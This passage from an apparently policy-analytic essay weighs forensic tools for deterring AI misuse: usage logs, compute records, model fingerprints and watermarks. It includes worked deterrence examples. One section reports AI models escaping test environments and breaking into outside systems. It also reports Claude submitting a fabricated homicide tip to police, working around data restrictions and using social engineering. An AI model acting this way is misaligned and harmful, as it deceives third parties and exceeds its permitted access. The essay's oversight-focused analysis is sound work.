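A drop in the exchanges that providers detect would also be ambiguous, because the companies might have stopped, moved to better proxies, or begun buying other people's conversations. Anthropic had already seen Moonshot switch to a more targeted approach, which may need fewer requests. An estimate that didn't depend on the providers' logs, such as one based on watermark traces in new Chinese models, would be more useful.

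### Naming six companies at once

The accusation against six companies is a poor test of whether one aggressive actor gives the others cover. The attribution model assumes a single attack that only one actor could have committed, so greater suspicion of one actor means less suspicion of the others. Here there were many campaigns at once, and the agencies concluded that all six companies were guilty, so greater certainty about DeepSeek need not make MiniMax look more innocent.

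The February accusation offers a slightly better comparison, because Anthropic named three companies but not Alibaba, whose large campaign followed two months later. Perhaps Alibaba drew less scrutiny while attention was on the other three. But the agencies say Alibaba was already distilling American models in late 2025, and Anthropic may simply have started looking for that activity. To separate these explanations, researchers would need each company's monthly traffic before and after the accusation, including traffic Anthropic did not recognise at the time.

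It is more plausible that labs give each other cover when the provider can trace requests only as far as a shared proxy. Suppose labs A and B each send 100,000 requests a day through the same proxy, and the provider cannot tell them apart. The chance that a given request came from B is 50%. If A triples its requests, that chance falls to 25%, and a government that punishes only identified companies is less likely to punish B.

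If the provider closes the station's accounts instead, one lab's aggression can put the others at greater risk, the opposite of what the model predicts. A's extra requests make the station easier to notice, and B loses its access along with A. The model leaves this out because its defender always punishes particular suspects, whereas a provider can shut down the channel they share.

### When the log-keeper is the suspect

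In the distillation cases, the provider was the victim, so it had a strong reason to search its logs. A provider's incentives are different when its own model may have caused the harm.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, in which it found three incidents where Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

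The review missed a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

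On 9 October Anthropic disclosed less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including one to the Philadelphia police.

Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page where police asked for tips about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting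 forms.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police learned of it nine days later, on 7 October, although it had been in their records the whole time. They then found it marked as spam and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

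The police failed to detect this because spam messages are routine. If an officer had read the tip and believed it, the police might have looked for a witness who didn't exist. Even if they had recognised it as false, they would probably have suspected a prankster before an AI company. The evidence pointing to Anthropic was in Anthropic's own log.

An admission like this is more credible than an accusation against a competitor, since Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain by inventing it. But the public still depends on the company to decide what to look for and what to report. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its report, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. These precautions are sensible, but without the names, outsiders cannot check most of the cases.

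### What independent access would change

A developer that finds an incident may do better to keep quiet. Suppose the developer would lose 40 in fines and reputation by reporting the incident, and 100 if it hid the incident and somebody found out. With a 10% chance of discovery, it would lose only 10 on average by staying silent. Reporting is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above 40%. Harsher treatment of developers that report incidents would raise that threshold, and a developer can avoid the choice by not looking for incidents.

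Independent access to logs would make discovery more likely and let outsiders, as well as the developer, decide which questions to ask. The fourth incident is the best evidence that such access matters, because Anthropic found it while preparing transcripts for an outside organisation. SecurityWeek reported that outside reviewers would have access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

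Reviewers would have to search for particular signs of an incident, such as contact with outside websites, and try several methods in case one missed something. Chip inspectors can rely on small random samples when they are looking for a run that used many chips, but such samples would probably miss rare incidents. If three of 141,006 test runs contain an incident, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of including any of them. Reviewers would need to examine about 75,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 90% chance.

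They would also need to know that the log was complete. A developer could regularly give an outside body a hash of its log, much as Shavit proposed for training records, so that any later deletion or change could be detected. The hash would not reveal customers' conversations, which the developer has good reasons to keep private. But it also would not reveal activity that the developer never recorded.

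Victims could help fill that gap. A website's own records show when a form arrived and from what address. If developers had to answer queries about such records, the Philadelphia police could have asked whether an AI agent had sent a suspicious tip on the night of 18 July. But they would first have had to notice the tip and guess which developers to ask.

Sometimes an outside body already holds the records. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests models, reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a Claude agent that used social engineering (manipulating people) during those tests. The UK institute did not have to wait for Anthropic to search its logs. An outside body has this advantage only for the tests it runs, and most of what a developer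 does with its models happens inside the company.

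## Which forensic investments buy the most deterrence

A regulator with a limited budget has to choose among compute records, model fingerprints, watermarks and usage logs. These tools are hard to compare because each detects a different offence and gives investigators only part of what they need to identify the culprit. The last column of the table contains inferences from the attribution model of Baliga and colleagues, not measured effects.

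| Tool | What it detects | Whom it identifies | Main false alarm | Kind of improvement (inferred from the model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute records | Large training runs on known chips | The chips' registered owner | Lawful work that looks like training | Helpful if the owner runs its own chips; harmful if the newly detected runs could belong to several customers or smugglers |
| Model fingerprints | A model derived from another | The developer of the original | A chance match after many comparisons | Helpful if someone releases a forbidden private model; harmful if matches are rare and a failed match makes the guilty look innocent |
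| Watermarks | Output from a marked model | The provider | A person's own text that a model translated or reworked | Little effect on users, whom the mark usually doesn't identify; harmful if a missing mark shifts suspicion to a provider that doesn't use one |
| Usage logs | Misuse of a provider's model | An account, and sometimes the company behind it | Honest bulk requests, such as research | Helpful if the trail leads past the proxy; harmful if it stops at a proxy that several suspects share |

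Whether a tool helps depends heavily on the offence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising places to check what leading developers are doing. That is reasonable for large runs on declared chips, but the methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) are mainly for work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, so smaller projects may escape them. A state could also hide a large run by splitting it among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a state could afford to use 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each instead of one with 100,000, even if this raised the cost by 30%.

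Fingerprints have a similar gap. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a test that recognises a model's family from internal patterns linked to refusing requests. The fingerprint survived fine-tuning and merging but was vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training, a change many criminals would want to make.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a regulator watches two developers, A and B. Each has a one-in-three chance of an opportunity to break the rules and uses half of its opportunities. The regulator detects 60% of violations, and its evidence points to the right developer in 80% of the cases it detects. When nobody has broken the rules, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm, which is equally likely to point to either developer. The regulator punishes only if its suspicion is above 75%.

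Over 600 occasions, each developer commits 100 violations. The evidence points to B after 48 of B's violations and 12 of A's. It also points to B in 20 false alarms. B is guilty in 48 of those 80 cases, so the regulator's suspicion of B is 60% and it does nothing.

The table compares three improvements, with violation rates held fixed. The added risk is how much a violation raises the developer's chance of punishment, in percentage points.

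| Change | Suspicion of the developer indicated | Added risk if the threshold is 75% | Added risk if the threshold is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 | 43 |
| Detection rises from 60% to 90% | 65% | 0 | 67 |
| Correct identification rises from 80% to 95% | 71% | 0 | 52 |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 77% | 47.5 | 47.5 |

Cutting false alarms is the only change that would raise suspicion of B above 75%, and any false-alarm rate below 2% would be enough. False alarms made up a quarter of the original evidence against B, and better detection would not remove any of them. Perfect detection would raise suspicion only to 67%, and perfect identification to exactly 75%.

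Developers would respond to these changes. Assume that half of their opportunities to commit violations aren't worth taking even without punishment, so they start by taking 50%. Better detection or identification alone wouldn't change that, because the regulator still wouldn't punish anyone. With fewer false alarms, the regulator would start punishing, and developers would give up violations worth less than 47.5% of the penalty. But suspicion would fall as violations became rarer. Once developers took only 30% of their opportunities, suspicion would be back at 75%, and if they took any fewer, the regulator would stop punishing. The violation rate can therefore fall from 50% to 30% at best.

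A lower threshold reverses the ranking. At 55% the regulator was already punishing, so better detection is the most valuable change at the old violation rates because it catches the most violators. But with 90% detection, the regulator would start to hesitate once the violation rate fell to about 29%, whereas with false alarms at 1%, it would not hesitate until the rate fell to about 5%. Better detection is therefore the better investment when violations are very profitable compared with the penalty, and reducing false alarms is better when the penalty is heavy enough to push violations close to zero.

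The best investment also depends on how good the evidence already is. If false alarms were already down to 2% but identification was right only 70% of the time, suspicion would start at 66%. Removing every false alarm would raise it only to 70%, while raising identification accuracy to 95% would raise it to 89%. False alarms would matter much less if both developers broke the rules at every opportunity. Each of the three improvements would then raise suspicion above 75%, and better identification would raise it most.

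The ranking also ignores difficulty. A tenfold cut in false alarms might cost far more than raising identification from 80% to 95%.

### Where to put the money

Before spending money on forensics, a regulator should find out how much certainty its own government requires before acting. It can check how strong the evidence was in past cases where officials acted and in those where they held back. The threshold will differ by penalty, since closing an account takes less evidence than imposing sanctions, and a criminal conviction takes more than either. Sometimes officials hold back for reasons other than weak evidence, as when the United States delayed sanctions on DeepSeek for diplomatic reasons.

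A regulator whose evidence falls short could add a milder penalty that it would be willing to use. Baliga and colleagues show that in their model, adding a harsher option never weakens deterrence, but adding a milder one can, because the defender may choose it where it would once have punished more harshly. Suppose the new penalty is a quarter as heavy as the old one, and the regulator will impose it at 60% suspicion. If the regulator would otherwise have done nothing, the added risk rises from zero to the equivalent of 11 points. If it would otherwise have imposed the heavy penalty, the added risk falls from 43 points to 11.

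Once the threshold is known, money should go to whatever gets a typical case over it. For compute records, that may mean learning to identify what caused a mismatch. Cankaya points out in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a mismatch may come from cheating, a random hardware error or faulty checking software. Deterrence suffers if a cheat can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a violation. Malfunctions are also common. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

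Cankaya recommends testing the system in advance to learn what its ordinary errors look like, and agreeing on a series of steps for investigating anything that doesn't fit them. Model tests can use the same approach. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) sets its standard for a match by first trying the test on models known to be unrelated. In the example, the regulator finally acts because of this kind of work, even though it detects no new violations.

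Detection and identification are worth more together. In the example, neither 90% detection nor 95% identification alone raises suspicion above 75%, but the two combined raise it to 78%. A violation then adds 80.5 percentage points to the risk of punishment, far more than it does when only false alarms are cut. Cutting false alarms still has one advantage because the regulator would start to hesitate at a violation rate of 30%, rather than 44% with the combined improvement. But if only half of the newly detected violations were traced to the right developer, suspicion would fall to 57%.

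For chips, pairing the two means finding out who used them as well as where they are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed making American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Insiders may also know who ordered a shipment, which a location signal cannot show. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports a separate bill that would create incentives for whistleblowers who report smuggling, modelled on a programme for securities fraud.

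Conclusive evidence that turns up only occasionally is a riskier investment. Suppose investigators can find a trace that proves B's guilt in a quarter of the cases where the evidence correctly points to B. When they don't find it, suspicion of B falls from 60% to 53%. A regulator with a 75% threshold gains, because it can now punish 12 of every 100 violations instead of none. A regulator with a 55% threshold used to punish in every case and now punishes only when the trace is found, so the added risk falls from 43 points to 12. To make up the loss, the trace would have to turn up in about nine out of ten correctly identified violations. A regulator that can't pay for such a thorough search should probably not start one, unless it can commit to punishing even when the trace is missing.

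The deterrent value of forensic evidence also depends on whom it concerns. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit to a policy should focus on the adversaries that are easiest to deter, even if others attack more. They are the adversaries whose attacks are easy to attribute or who respond strongly to a small increase in risk. The result is about threats of punishment, but the reasoning also applies to forensic spending. That spending is better aimed at a company that is unsure whether a banned training run is worth the risk than at a military programme that would go ahead almost regardless of the risk.

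### What the programmes cost

Most of the published costs are for compute records, and some are surprisingly low. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that software checks on chips' locations would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

A law requiring such checks would cost the government more. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO)'s *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the extra administrative cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, which would pay for ten staff. It leaves out what exporters would spend on the security mechanisms, because exporters already need a licence and the budget rules don't count new licence conditions as mandates. CBO estimated a cost of $45 million over the same period for a separate bill that would let the same bureau hire up to 25 experts.

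The Senate may add three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures that lawmakers want in the act (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

Recording what a data centre does costs more than locating its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that storing a year of outgoing traffic from a cluster of 100,000 chips would require about €22.5 million of disks, or €225 per chip, which is less than 1% of the data centre's cost. The storage estimate is deliberately high, but it leaves out guards, inspectors and the computers needed to re-run the work. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a verification system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware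 it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Some methods would take years to develop. *Zero Knowledge Verification Frontier AI Training* proposes cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, and estimates that they would add less than 10% to the work of training. A usable prototype would take about three years, compared with six to ten for specially designed chips. *Compute verification might be a very significant part of coordination* estimates that Nvidia's chips could have built-in verification no earlier than 2028, even if the company could change its plans immediately. A regulator that expects violations before then should spend first on methods that work with existing equipment.

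Model tests are cheap by comparison. Zhang and colleagues estimated that running one test in full for their study would take a single chip more than 240 days, or about $17,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Much of the expense of usage logs is in reviewing them, as when Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for a handful of incidents.

Doleac could estimate the cost of preventing an offence with DNA profiles because the police keep statistics on crime. Nobody has a comparable count of banned training runs or secretly copied models, so a regulator can use the figures above to compare what the tools cost but can only guess how many violations each would prevent.

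### Privacy, secrets and control of the records

Forensic programmes also burden people who have done nothing wrong. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected to the proposed cloud rule partly because it could harm users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. In June 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a text on chip security that would allow flexibility in countries whose privacy laws call for a different approach. It would also let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a security check fails. If most failures came from congested networks or unplugged chips, those reports would add to the false alarms that keep the regulator in the example from acting.

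*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that owners could also use location records to show that their chips have not gone to a forbidden buyer. Clearing innocent owners leaves fewer suspects, which strengthens the evidence against the rest.

Developers worry about their secrets too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* would leave the full record with the data centre's operator and give inspectors only hashes. But if each hash covered fewer than about seven tokens of ordinary text, an inspector with one specialised chip could work out the text by trial and error in less than a month. Covering more text with each hash solves this problem. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns more broadly that if attackers found a flaw in compulsory tracking software, they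 could exploit it on every chip running that software.

Whoever controls the records can decide which violations come to light. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act would let the Secretary of Commerce monitor how exported chips are used and collect data from exporters. This would give the government its own evidence, but also a detailed view of foreign companies' business. Leaving the records with the operator better protects its secrets but gives it a chance to destroy evidence. Cankaya proposes counting a missing record as a failed check, so an operator that deleted evidence of a banned run would still have to explain the gap.

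Better evidence about one actor can make others more likely to frame it. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things being equal, attackers are more likely to imitate an actor whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. A provider with a well-known watermark faces this risk. *SELF* (2025) warns that an accuser could also cheat with one older fingerprinting method, by choosing inputs that make two unrelated models look similar. Part of any forensic budget should therefore fund attempts to forge the evidence before anyone relies on it.

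### The case for prevention

Money for forensics might do more good if it were spent on making violations harder to carry out or less damaging. Better security for model weights works against thieves whom nobody can identify and governments that nobody dares to punish. In the attribution model, it also leaves each actor less able to hide behind the others' attacks.

In the worked example, a security measure that blocks half of all violations would cut them from 200 to 100 in 600 occasions, while reducing false alarms could cut them only to 120. Doing both would achieve no more than the security measure alone, because violations would then be so rare that suspicion would reach only 74% even with few false alarms, just too low for the regulator to act. A less rigid regulator would gain something from doing both, but prevention still makes the remaining evidence less convincing.

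Prevention matters most when the harm is permanent. *Governing the Hardware Substrate* points out that software safety measures can't be restored once a model's weights are public, and punishing the culprit would not get the weights back. Deterrence then has to work every time. If ten groups could each release a dangerous model, and the threat of punishment independently stopped each of them 80% of the time, the chance that none went ahead would be only 11%. Security that is 80% effective has the same weakness. This is a strong argument for also investing in resilience, such as fixing software flaws before a released model can exploit them, since resilience limits the damage no matter who is responsible.

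The argument for prevention is weakest when a developer plans a banned training run in its own data centre. A regulator can't lock the developer out of its own building, and without records it may never learn of the run. Here the best forensic investment is probably reliable records of declared chips, with enough testing that a developer can't easily dismiss a mismatch as a malfunction. For stolen weights and misuse by customers, security and account controls should usually come first, because watermarks and model tests often can't identify the person responsible.
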